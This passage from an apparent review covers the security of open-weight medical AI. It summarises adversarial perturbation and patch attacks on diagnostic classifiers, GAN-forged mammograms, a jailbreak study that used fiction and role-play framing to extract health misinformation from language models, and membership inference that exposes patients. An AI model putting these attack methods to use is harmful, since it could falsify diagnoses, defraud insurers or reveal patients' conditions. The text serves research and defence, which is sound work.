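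The image attacks described in earlier sections would not work directly on these installations, because the DeepSeek models of early 2025 could not read images. Attackers can instead mislead a language model with words, which requires neither gradients nor weights. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write convincing support for false or misleading health claims, such as that smoking is healthy. If a model refused, they presented the request as fiction or told the model to play a doctor writing a blog. DeepSeek-R1 eventually complied in 49 of 50 cases. The most resistant model, a closed OpenAI model accessed through Microsoft's Copilot, complied in 35 of the 50.

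Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, not a hospital's installation, and the person making the request wanted the false text. The test therefore shows that the model's safeguards are weak, but not that an outsider could change the advice a doctor receives about a patient.

### Devices that regulators have cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 devices that use AI by 5 December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The agency publishes summaries for many of these devices, but they don't reliably show which devices contain an open model. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, note that earlier audits found gaps in what the summaries disclose about how manufacturers developed their models.

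Vendors sometimes name the base model in their marketing. Tempus' product page *pFM* says that Paige PanCancer Detect, which looks for suspicious tissue across more than 40 types of cancer, was "Developed on Virchow". Paige had earlier released versions of Virchow and of PRISM, its whole-slide model, according to Fierce Biotech's *Paige publishes open-source AI pathology models for cancer R&D*. The UCLA team's pattern badly disrupted a related encoder, Virchow2, among others. But Tempus offers PanCancer Detect for research use only, and the product may not contain the weights that Paige released.

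When a vendor does not name its base model, an attacker has to guess which surrogate to use, and a hospital cannot tell whether its software has inherited a weakness reported in a published encoder.

None of the experiments in the earlier sections attacked a device that a regulator had cleared. Nie and colleagues misled commercial models such as GPT-5.4, but these are general-purpose products, and the images were everyday photographs. To test whether a cleared device is vulnerable, researchers would have to send altered scans through its normal intake, where the software may resize, compress or reject them for poor quality before they reach the model.

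### Court cases and false reports

Wang and Zhou searched China's public database of court judgments and found no medical liability dispute caused by AI software. They did find widely shared news stories about such cases, but the stories were false. One described a court hearing on 13 March 2025 in a made-up case, in which a family demanded three million yuan after an AI misdiagnosis. The story named the Beijing court and set out each party's arguments.

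The search is weak evidence about attacks. Hospitals had been using DeepSeek for only a few months, and a court database leaves out disputes settled privately and errors that nobody noticed. A patient harmed by an altered scan would probably sue over a misdiagnosis without knowing that anyone had tampered with the image. A hospital that noticed a wave of errors might blame the model, since COVID-Net also failed without being attacked. To prove an attack, investigators would need the original image, or some record of it, to compare with the one the software received.

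### Finlayson's attacks on three classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues at Harvard and MIT made the best-known case for taking these attacks seriously in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They built three classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time, to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They made each classifier by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

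They tried two attacks. One was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02, about five of 255 brightness levels if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The other was an adversarial patch, a conspicuous picture that covers part of the image. The attacker optimises a single patch over many images, positions, sizes and angles so that it works on new images. As a control, the researchers pasted in a patch made from the real image that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the target class.

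For the black-box versions, they computed each attack on a separately trained network of the same architecture. The table shows accuracy, followed by AUC.

| Images given to the classifier | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% / 0.910 | 94.9% / 0.937 | 87.6% / 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% / 0.000 | 0.0% / 0.000 | 0.0% / 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% / 0.002 | 15.1% / 0.014 | 37.9% / 0.071 |
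| Patch from a real image | 78.5% / 0.828 | 92.1% / 0.539 | 67.5% / 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% / 0.000 | 0.0% / 0.000 | 0.0% / 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% / 0.000 | 9.7% / 0.004 | 1.4% / 0.000 |

The skin classifier still classified 37.9% of images correctly under the black-box PGD attack, although its AUC had fallen almost to zero. This is possible because AUC measures only whether melanomas score higher than harmless moles. For example, a classifier might report melanoma when its score is above 0.5. If an attack gives every melanoma a score of 0.1 and every harmless mole 0.4, the ranking is completely reversed and the AUC is 0, but the classifier still correctly clears all the harmless moles.

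The black-box results are strong partly because the surrogate closely resembled the target. The two networks had the same architecture and presumably both started from ImageNet weights, the combination that Bortsova and colleagues later found most favourable to an attacker on retinal images. Finlayson and colleagues argued that such similarity would be common in practice, because nearly all successful medical classifiers at the time were fine-tuned versions of a few public networks. They relied on their own judgement that the PGD changes were invisible and report no test with doctors.

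### The argument from billing fraud

Finlayson and colleagues thought medicine was unusually exposed to attacks because so much money depends on diagnoses. In the United States, insurers pay hospitals and doctors according to diagnosis and procedure codes, and some providers choose codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies. The researchers cite an estimate that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to respond by requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before paying.

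Their main example is a dermatologist whom insurers pay for each operation. A real dermatologist in Florida had received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. In the example, an insurer requires every skin photograph to pass through a melanoma classifier before it approves surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could perturb pictures of harmless moles so that the classifier labels them malignant. If the dermatologist did this only with moles that are hard to judge, a human reviewer might not find anything wrong with the photographs.

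Drug companies and insurers could also have a motive to alter images. A drug company could alter scans so that tumours appear to shrink in a clinical trial, if a regulator accepted an algorithm's measurements. An insurer that had to pay for eye surgery after a positive result could alter mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. All these examples are hypothetical and depend on insurers or regulators letting software make the decision.

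Finlayson and colleagues also expected weaknesses to last because hospitals are slow to replace software. In 2013, most American hospitals still used a disease coding system from 1978, although its successor had come out in 1990. A product built on a vulnerable open model might likewise stay in use long after researchers had published an attack on that model.

### Simpler ways to cheat or cause harm

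Someone who can alter images inside a hospital can often do damage without computing a perturbation, for example by replacing a scan with another patient's, deleting it, or changing the written report. An intruder with access to the server that runs the AI software could change its result directly. Billing fraud rarely requires an altered image either. The Florida dermatologist did not use one, and a provider can seek a higher payment by entering a different billing code.

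Finlayson and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search its files to see whether anyone had submitted it before. Either check could expose a substituted image, but a perturbed image would pass both because the patient's anatomy is intact.

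This answer works only if the insurer runs such checks. A forger could also edit only the finding, for example by inserting a tumour into the patient's own scan. Such an edit would probably pass an identity check too, and image generators can make it convincing without access to the diagnostic model.

Adversarial perturbations are most useful to someone who legitimately supplies images to an automated system that another organisation controls. The dermatologist in the example does not need to break in, cannot edit the insurer's records, and can learn from each approval or refusal whether the attack worked. If the insurer's classifier came from a published model, the dermatologist could also test images on a close surrogate before submitting them. For an intruder already inside a hospital's network, a perturbation has fewer advantages over cruder methods. It is harder to notice, but a radiologist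 who looks at the scan can still see the true finding.

### Where someone could alter an image

A scanner or camera typically sends its images to an archive, where radiologists open them. The archive or another program also passes copies to the AI software, which resizes each image, runs the model and returns a result. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) note in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that hackers or malware could alter any image they can reach without authorisation. An attacker's options depend on where along this path they reach the image.

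| Point in the path | Who might reach it | What they could change | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the camera takes the picture | Someone with physical access to the camera | A patch fixed to the lens | The same mark on every image |
| Between the device and the archive | Staff, technicians or malware | The image file | A fingerprint of the file that the device stored earlier |
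| In the archive | An administrator or intruder | New and old images | The same fingerprint, or copies held elsewhere |
| On the way to an insurer or outside service | The provider that sends the image | The copy that the recipient gets | Comparison with the original |
| On the server that runs the model | An administrator or intruder | The prepared image, or the result | Running the archived image through the model again |

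The file fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one pixel almost certainly changes the code. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices could store a hash of every picture as soon as they create it. Anyone who suspected tampering could then recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. The stored hash must be out of the attacker's reach. The comparison also needs the original file, since ordinary compression or resizing changes the code too.

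A patch on the lens would get around this check, because the camera would store a hash of an image that already contained the patch. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor using one to make an outside system report disease in every patient, but they tested their patches only digitally. An object stuck to a lens is out of focus, so the camera might not reproduce the pattern well enough to fool the system. An insurer would also have reason to investigate a practice that reported disease in every patient.

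At most of these points, a perturbation must also remain effective after the software processes the image. An attacker who alters the image on the server after this processing avoids that problem, but could usually change the result directly.

### Whether radiologists notice

Zhou and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh tested software and radiologists on forged mammograms. They collected 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had breast cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained a classifier to detect cancer and kept a tenth of the data for testing.

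They made the forgeries with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which teaches the first to make convincing images. Despite the name, a GAN's images are not necessarily adversarial examples in the sense used so far. One of the Pittsburgh generators inserted signs of cancer into healthy mammograms, and another removed them from mammograms that showed cancer.

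The classifier had correctly identified 44 of the 74 test images with cancer. After the generator removed the cancer from those 44, the classifier labelled 42 of them healthy. It had also correctly labelled 319 of the 364 images without cancer as healthy. After the generator inserted cancer into those 319, the classifier labelled 209 of them cancerous. Altogether, 251 of the 363 forgeries (69.1%) changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

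The classifier was "fooled" in a different way from COVID-Net, because "no cancer" is a reasonable description of a picture from which a forger has removed a tumour. When the researchers scored it by what the forgeries were meant to show, the classifier separated the two kinds of forgery better than it separated real images (AUC 0.94 against 0.82). Zhou and colleagues add that an attacker could possibly train such a generator on mammograms from elsewhere. Keeping a diagnostic model's weights secret would not prevent this.

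Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images was real. About half were forged, but the specialists did not know the proportion. After studying 100 pairs of real and forged images with the differences marked, they judged 440 new images. The table shows the shares they recognised correctly before and after this training.

| Reader's experience | Forgeries, before | Forgeries, after | Real images, before | Real images, after |
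|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The published range of 29% to 71% overstates some readers' ability. The least experienced reader recognised 44% of the forgeries but also failed to recognise 39% of the real images as real, and so could hardly tell the two apart. Experience did not predict success among the others, since the best reader had seven years' experience and the most experienced reader found the fewest forgeries.

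Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced readers recognise forgeries. The figures clearly support this only for the reader with 12 years of experience. The reader with 13 years found more forgeries after training but also doubted many more real images, and the other two found about as many forgeries as before.

False alarms would be a serious obstacle in a clinic. If one mammogram in 10,000 were a forgery, the best reader, who failed to recognise 6% of real images as real, would question about 600 genuine mammograms for every forgery, and would still miss 29% of forgeries. Radiologists in routine work are not looking for forgeries, so they might notice fewer. But they normally have the patient's earlier images and notes, which could reveal that a tumour has appeared or vanished implausibly. The images in the study also had a lower resolution than clinical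 mammograms.

Zhou and colleagues think experts may catch faint perturbations, such as those FGSM and PGD produce, more easily than forgeries. Even if the noise is invisible, the software's answer does not match what the image shows. A radiologist who sees an obvious tumour and a negative result has good reason to distrust that result. The study did not test this, because its readers made no diagnoses and saw no output from the software.

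That protection also requires someone to read the image. Finlayson and colleagues note that in April 2018 the FDA authorised the first system to make a diagnosis from images without a clinician's input. The system detects diabetic eye disease. If a perturbation hid the disease from such a system, the patient might not see an eye specialist until the next screening or until their sight got worse.

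## Arguments over whether openness helps or harms security

Developers have to decide how much of a medical model to publish without knowing how likely attacks on similar systems are. Researchers disagree about how much they should publish, partly because some are thinking of finished clinical products and others of research models.

### Withholding the design of clinical systems

Bortsova and colleagues give the most specific advice to disclose less. Their advice covers systems that will go into clinical use, and they first ask whether the users have a motive to manipulate the output and whether they could alter the input without anyone noticing. The dermatologist in Finlayson's example, who sends photographs to an insurer's classifier, has both the motive and the opportunity.

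If the answer to both questions is yes, Bortsova and colleagues advise the developer to make it harder for an attacker to train a similar surrogate. This means keeping secret the architecture, the starting weights and any details that could identify the training data, such as the names of public datasets, the mix of patients and the scanning protocols. They also suggest using fewer standard components, for instance a custom architecture or random starting weights. They reason that known defences against adversarial examples work only partly and that attacks tend to transfer better between similar models.

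They say developers should still publish how they tested a system and describe the test data, because outsiders could not otherwise judge whether the system is safe and accurate. The team also published its own code and all the models from its experiments, so its advice is not an argument against reference models.

A clinical product built on an open model has a public architecture and public starting weights, which conflicts with relying on secrecy for security. Hiding the name of the base model gives only modest protection if developers in a field rely on a few popular encoders, because an attacker can try each in turn or compute a single adversarial pattern using several at once.

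Avoiding public weights may also reduce accuracy, as Bortsova and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend it only as a supplement to other defences and only where the loss is small. In their tests, a retinal classifier trained on a few thousand images was far less accurate without ImageNet weights. A loss of that size would harm patients in routine use, even if no one attacked the system.

### Independent checks

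The best-known argument for releasing medical models is more about science than security. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their AI system had outperformed radiologists at breast cancer screening in some settings. They published neither the training code nor the weights. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody else could verify the result. For two of the system's three networks, the original paper gave neither the length of training nor the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step.

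Haibe-Kains and colleagues wanted Google to release the code and the trained model. They recognised that the model's weights might reveal information about patients in the training data, but noted that a training method called differential privacy limits this. Where patient data had to stay private, they asked that at least a few independent investigators be allowed to check the analysis.

McKinney and colleagues replied that researchers could apply for access to the larger of their two image collections, and they supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They still declined to release the model, arguing that regulators would probably classify it as a medical device, so releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse. They added that liability for errors was unsettled and that companies needed to earn money from such systems to keep developing them. They also said the weights might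 expose private training data, but they did not mention adversarial examples.

Google later published MedGemma under terms that make the companies that build clinical products responsible for them. These terms address the worries about regulation and liability, at least for Google, but the concern about patient data remains.

Public release has also let outsiders check other models. Because COVID-Net's weights were public, another group could test it on X-rays from a new source and found that it performed badly. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) describes software that runs several released breast cancer models on any dataset a user chooses and compares their accuracy. A hospital can use the software to see how the models perform on its own patients. Errors found this way would harm patients even without an attacker, so the benefit of finding them is more certain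 than the security risk of publication.

Such checks are still uncommon. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 studies, found that only 65 (17.5%) shared any code, even on request. Independent investigators could test a model under a confidentiality agreement, without its weights being released to everyone, but fewer people would then examine it, and the developer would choose them.

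### Local use and access for poorer health systems

A hospital that downloads a model can run it on its own computers, so no scan has to leave the building. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) consider this especially important in healthcare, where privacy rules restrict data transfers. The hospital can also fine-tune the model on its records without sharing them.

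A hospital that holds the weights controls which version it uses. The provider of a closed service can alter or retire a model after a hospital has tested it, whereas a downloaded file stays the same until the hospital replaces it. Access to a closed service can also end abruptly, as it did in 2026 when US export controls temporarily cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic.

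Poorer health systems benefit from open models because someone else has paid for the most expensive stage of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Llama 2, Meta's family of general language models, would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 computing prices. Fine-tuning a finished model costs far less, and local developers can adapt it to languages and diseases that the original developer neglected. Qmed Asia, for example, built its guideline service in Malaysia on the small version of MedGemma.

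These benefits depend on having suitable computers and people who can maintain the software. A rural clinic with neither may do better with a closed service that someone else keeps secure, provided it has a reliable connection and is allowed to send its scans abroad.

### Security without secrecy

Cryptographers have long argued against relying on secret designs. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. By the same reasoning, a developer should not call a diagnostic model safe merely because attackers lack its weights, which an employee could leak or an intruder could steal.

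Bortsova and colleagues accept part of this argument. They cite advice from Nicholas Carlini and other security researchers to test a model against an attacker who knows everything about it, including its defences. But they add tests with attackers who know less, because real attackers rarely know that much and developers also need a realistic estimate of the danger. They think a company testing its own closed product could reasonably omit the attacker who knows everything and keep its test procedure private.

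Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's design can be public because its secrecy depends on a short key that the user can easily replace after a leak. The developer of a neural network can keep its weights secret, but they determine how the model works, so replacing them means training it again. Direct attacks that used the weights reduced the accuracy of several ordinary medical classifiers to zero. The principle is therefore a good reason to test every clinical model as if its weights were public, but it does not make it safe to publish a model that fails the test.

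### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of openness often compare open models with open-source software, which any programmer can inspect for flaws. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well this comparison holds for large language models and notes that whether openness improves security is disputed even for software. One study it cites found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of security flaws, and some serious flaws in public code went unnoticed for years.

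Programmers can read code and work out what it will do, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. For example, the pattern that disrupts the image model UNI2-h is not visible in its weights, and researchers found it only by calculating gradients. Attackers and defenders can do this calculation equally well.

A user can often rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result matches the official version bit for bit. Retraining a large language model is too expensive for most users, and it produces different weights each time, even with the same data. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that published weights came from the published data, or rule out a hidden backdoor. Image classifiers cost less to train, and Minagi and colleagues trained one from scratch to check an explanation. But the results still vary between training runs, and outsiders cannot retrain a model if its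 patient data is private.

Models are also harder to repair than ordinary programs. Programmers can often fix a program by changing a few lines, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Zingg and colleagues report that repairing a language model with few resources is unreliable and sometimes only hides the flaw. Among medical classifiers, retraining greatly reduced the success of one attack on COVID-Net but hardly helped a skin classifier. Repairing either kind of model also doesn't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

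Medical classifiers are more like ordinary software than language models are in one respect, which is that a repair can protect whoever installs it. An attack on a medical classifier has to work on the copy that a hospital or insurer is running. If the hospital installs a repaired model, it gains whatever protection the repair offers, even though the attacker still has the old weights. Many attacks on language models are jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to help with something it should refuse, such as making a weapon. The attacker runs the model and the victims are other people, so the attacker keeps using the old version when a repaired one appears.

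Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours attackers on language models, mainly because the models are hard to repair and attackers can keep using a flawed version. The second reason does not apply to medical classifiers, so the conclusion is weaker for them.

On the other hand, open weights may help attackers more against image classifiers than against language models. Zingg and colleagues find that having a language model's weights can help attackers, but they note that attacks without the weights already succeed in many cases. Attackers who lack a medical classifier's weights sometimes achieve very little. For example, the universal patterns of Hirano's group hardly worked on other chest X-ray networks.

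Another danger of open language models is that users can remove the models' safety training by fine-tuning them. This applies to MedGemma, which generates text, but not to image classifiers, which have no safety training to remove because they never refuse requests.

Zingg and colleagues do not recommend a single degree of openness. They suggest open weights may suit users who want to run and adapt a model themselves, even if the training data stays private. People with little technical knowledge, they think, may be safer with a closed model. A government that must approve models could inspect a closed one under a private agreement. They also ask researchers to measure how much risk each published component adds.

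### Open models as a help to defenders

In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue that openness can improve safety because outsiders can examine an open model and its users can add protections suited to their own circumstances. Communities with different languages and cultures can also decide for themselves what counts as harmful. The paper came out of a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, which Mozilla and Columbia University organised in San Francisco in November 2024.

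François and colleagues regard safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. This fits medicine well, because whether an altered X-ray harms a patient depends on who can access the image and whether a radiologist also looks at it. They mention speech-recognition tools that have inserted made-up treatments into patients' records, an error that a hospital's own software developers may be best placed to catch.

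They also cite CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which says most security experts think that publishing programs for finding security flaws helps defenders more than attackers, who can often get them anyway. This reasoning suits a medical model that researchers use to study weaknesses but no hospital uses for diagnosis. It is less convincing when a clinical product contains the published weights, because the attacker then gets a copy of part of the target as well as a tool.

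Zingg and colleagues agree that open models have been valuable for research. Much of what people know about the weaknesses of language models came from experiments on open ones, and developers then used that knowledge to examine closed models. In medical imaging, too, the UCLA team could warn about pathology encoders only because it had their weights.

The San Francisco group included employees of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models and so have an interest in the outcome. Its paper is mainly a research agenda and does not measure whether open or closed models cause more harm. François and colleagues acknowledge large gaps, including a shortage of safety tests for models that combine images and text. MedGemma is a model of this type.

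### The marginal risk of a new chest X-ray model

Kapoor and colleagues try to make this debate more precise by asking about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what attackers could do without it. Their method has six steps: describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences; look for evidence of the risk that open models add; consider how easily defences could improve; and state the remaining uncertainties. They applied it to seven earlier studies of the misuse of open models and found six of the analyses incomplete.

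They judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because people without technical skill can use open image generators that others have fine-tuned to depict a particular person.

The same method can be applied to a hypothetical medical case. Suppose a hospital group trains a classifier on its own chest X-rays and publishes the weights. A dishonest clinic wants an insurer's closed software to classify healthy patients as having pneumonia, so that the insurer pays for treatment. The clinic supplies the images, so it can alter them before sending them.

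The clinic can already download COVID-Net, MedGemma or the chest X-ray classifiers in TorchXRayVision, an open software library. It can also train a surrogate on the public CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR collections, which together contain about 600,000 chest X-rays. Computing time need not cost much. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) estimates that repeating all its experiments, which involved training well over a thousand small medical models, would take about 900 hours on one data-centre graphics card. That comes to about $1,600 at the $1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues assumed for a card of this type. Most of the models read images of only 64 × 64 pixels, so a realistic surrogate would cost more to train than one of these, but the clinic needs only one or a few.

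Such a surrogate might already work fairly well. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks on a chest classifier still did damage when the surrogate was trained on different images, especially if the two models had the same architecture. If the insurer uses a general vision-language model instead, the clinic may not need a medical surrogate, since MedFocusLeak used general-purpose encoders. The hospital group's release does not weaken the main existing defences, which are having a doctor look at the X-ray and comparing it with the original file.

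What the release adds depends on what the insurer's software contains.

| Insurer's software | Best option before the release | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the new model | Attack from an existing or home-made surrogate | One more surrogate, which may be no better |
| A separate model trained on the hospital group's X-rays | Attack from a surrogate trained on other X-rays | A surrogate that has learned from the same private data |
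| A product fine-tuned from the new model | Attack from a surrogate with different starting weights | The product's starting weights |
| The new model itself, which the hospital group also sells as a closed service | Attack by transfer or through repeated queries | A direct attack that the clinic can test in advance |

In the second case, experiments by Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the attacker gains moderately if the two models also share an architecture, and almost nothing if they do not. In the last case, the gain could be large, depending on how good the clinic's surrogate already was. In Finlayson's chest X-ray tests, an attack from a closely matched surrogate was nearly as damaging as a direct one.

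In the third case, the risk added by the release depends on what the company would have used instead of the new model. The release adds little if the company would have started from an older open model or from ImageNet weights, which the clinic could also download. It adds more if the company would have trained a model entirely from private weights. The hospital group cannot know in advance which of these the company would have done.

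The release could also help the clinic copy the insurer's software, but only if the new model is a better starting point than existing ones. It also gives the company a way to defend itself, since it can run the same attacks on its product before selling it.

Releasing the weights of a model that resembles existing ones and is not part of any clinical product probably adds little risk of adversarial attack. That risk can grow later if companies build on the model, and the hospital group will not be able to withdraw the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that, for general AI models, a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow. It also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with the alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) considers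 it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

Kapoor and colleagues hope that open models will make AI systems more varied, because users can adapt the models. A single flaw would then be less likely to affect every system. This may not happen in medicine if many companies leave the same encoder frozen and train only a small classifier on top.

Small risks can also accumulate. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog that does not notice the water around it slowly heating up. Each new open chest X-ray model may add little to the danger from those already released, yet attackers end up with a large collection of surrogates. The report therefore recommends setting a limit on total risk before judging each release by what it adds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that small increases can add up. Better defences, however, can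 keep the added risk low.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method for assessing marginal risk does not weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of keeping a model closed, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### What a model can reveal about its patients

The hospital group's release also creates a risk that older models do not, because its model was trained on X-rays that nobody else has. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. The attack relies on models often being slightly more confident about records in their training data.

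Knowing that a patient was in the training data may be harmless if the model learned from a hospital's general population, but it reveals much more if everyone in the data had the same disease. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An attacker who shows that someone's blood test was in the training data learns that the person has or had cancer.

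In the Technical University of Munich article *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Georg Kaissis, a senior member of the team, says an attacker needs access to the model, the targeted patient's record, and other models trained on similar data. Moritz Knolle gives the hypothetical example of a former cancer patient whose insurer obtains the result of such an attack and charges a higher premium.

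To decide whether the model's confidence is suspiciously high, the attacker compares it with that of reference models. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the correct diagnosis. The attacker converts it to ln(p / (1 − p)), because these values tend to follow a bell curve. Suppose the converted values have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ among models trained with the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ among models trained without it. The success of the attack on this record is then

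AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Here the AUC is the chance that a model trained with the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it.

Suppose an ordinary X-ray typically gets a probability of 90% from models that were not trained on it and 91% from models that were. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the AUC is 0.57, so an attacker trying to tell whether a model was trained on the X-ray does little better than guessing. If the X-ray is unusual and its probability rises from 90% to 97%, the AUC is 0.96 and the attacker will nearly always be right.

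Knolle and colleagues measured this for individual patients in seven collections of clinical data, including X-rays, mammograms, skin and retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each collection, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. If a patient had several records, they counted the most vulnerable one.

The average success of the attacks was close to guessing, which is why earlier studies had found little danger. But every collection contained a few patients whom the attacks could identify almost perfectly. If one patient in 1,000 had an AUC of 1 and all the others 0.5, the average would be 0.5005, almost the same as guessing.

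Larger models exposed more patients. In the skin collection, no image had an AUC of 0.95 or higher with the smallest network. The share of such images rose to one in 10,000 with a larger network, one in 1,000 with a transformer, and one in ten when the transformer used images twice as wide and high. The last model had also been trained on millions of ordinary photographs, so it differed in more than size. The collection does not identify patients, so the researchers treated each image as a separate person. They found a similar but weaker trend in CheXpert.

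Patients from small groups were often at greater risk. Records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable 1% of emergency department records as in the whole collection. In the mammography data, suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as overall, although the models were trained to judge breast density, without cancer labels.

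The attack needs only the model's confidence, not its weights, and can work with a single query about the patient's record, so a closed service that reports probabilities is vulnerable too. Knolle and colleagues say that attackers with the weights pose a greater threat, but they did not test this. For language models, Zingg and colleagues report that having the weights makes membership inference only marginally stronger. Publishing the weights still removes some protection, because the developer can no longer limit who queries the model or notice suspicious use.

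Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published TorchXRayVision classifiers, using a third model from the same library as the only reference. This required no training and no graphics card. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, far below the near-perfect results for the most vulnerable patients, which were calculated on the assumption that the attacker can estimate both bell curves accurately. The lower figures are hard to interpret because each classifier's training X-rays came from one hospital and the other X-rays came from a different one, so the attacks may have partly distinguished between hospitals. The team expects real attackers to face such differences too.

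One recommendation is to use strict access control, differential privacy or both for models that put patients at risk. Developers can't strictly control access to weights that anyone can download, though a gated release can restrict who gets the first copy. With differential privacy, the developer limits how much any one record can change the weights and adds random noise at each step of training. The developer could then publish the model with a mathematical limit on what it reveals about each record.

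In tests by Knolle and colleagues, stronger privacy settings made the attacks less successful. At the strongest setting, some patients were still more exposed than the limit for a single record allowed, because they had contributed several records. Developers would therefore have to calculate the protection for each patient rather than for each record. The team cites recent work in which strong protection reduced accuracy only slightly, but expects some loss of accuracy for rare diseases, because a model has to learn from unusual patients to recognise others like them.

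## Tests of defences and the rules for release

The publisher of a medical model decides who can download it and how much to train it to resist attacks. The company or hospital that deploys a product decides how images reach the model and who may query it. Both can reduce the risk from open weights, but researchers have tested few of the available measures on medical models.

### Gated and staged release

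A gated release gives the publisher a list of the people who asked for the weights. Mahmood Lab knows the name, institution and stated purpose of everyone who obtained UNI2-h from its own page. The lab can refuse an applicant, warn registered users about a newly found weakness and hold them to the licence.

The list does not show where the weights went next. The copy of UNI2-h that a third party posted without an application form had about 4% as many downloads in a month as the official page. The laboratory has no record of who downloaded that copy, and the number of people is unknown because one person or program can download a file many times. Hugging Face also gives every applicant an identical file, so a leaked copy does not reveal who leaked it.

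A gate therefore deters casual attackers more than determined ones. It also shuts out some legitimate users. The UCLA team could study UNI2-h, but an independent security tester without an institutional email address could not apply for access.

In a staged release, a small group gets the model first and everyone else gets it later. This helps only if the first group looks for weaknesses and the publisher fixes them before the next stage. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* records a fault that such a group might have caught. Google released the four-billion-parameter version on 20 May 2025 and corrected it on 9 July, because a missing end-of-image marker had slightly lowered its performance on tasks that combine images and text. Anyone who downloaded the model in those seven weeks kept the fault until they replaced their copy. A staged release delays access for most users, and after the last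 stage attackers have the same file as everyone else.

### Publishing one version and deploying another

A company can publish a research version of its model and sell a product with different weights. An attacker then cannot test an attack on an exact copy of the product, but an attack developed on the research version may still transfer. In the retinal tests by Bortsova and colleagues, attacks developed on a surrogate that shared the target's architecture and ImageNet starting weights reduced the target's AUC to zero. Changing the weights would give very little protection if the research version were this similar to the product.

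The attack did much less damage when the surrogate had a different architecture and random starting weights. But an attacker could build a better surrogate from ImageNet weights instead of using the research version. The company also loses part of the benefit of openness, because outsiders who test the research version learn less about the product that patients depend on.

### Robust training before release

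A publisher can train a model on adversarial examples before releasing it. Attackers also get the retrained weights, so the publisher has to test the retrained model with new direct attacks. This kind of retraining made COVID-Net much more resistant to one type of adversarial pattern but barely helped a skin classifier.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports a stronger result for medical vision-language models. The researchers used adversarial images both in ordinary fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Under a PGD attack, the accuracy of models fine-tuned only on unaltered images fell to about 25%. The best hardened model was 84.45% accurate under attack, compared with 91.47% on unaltered images.

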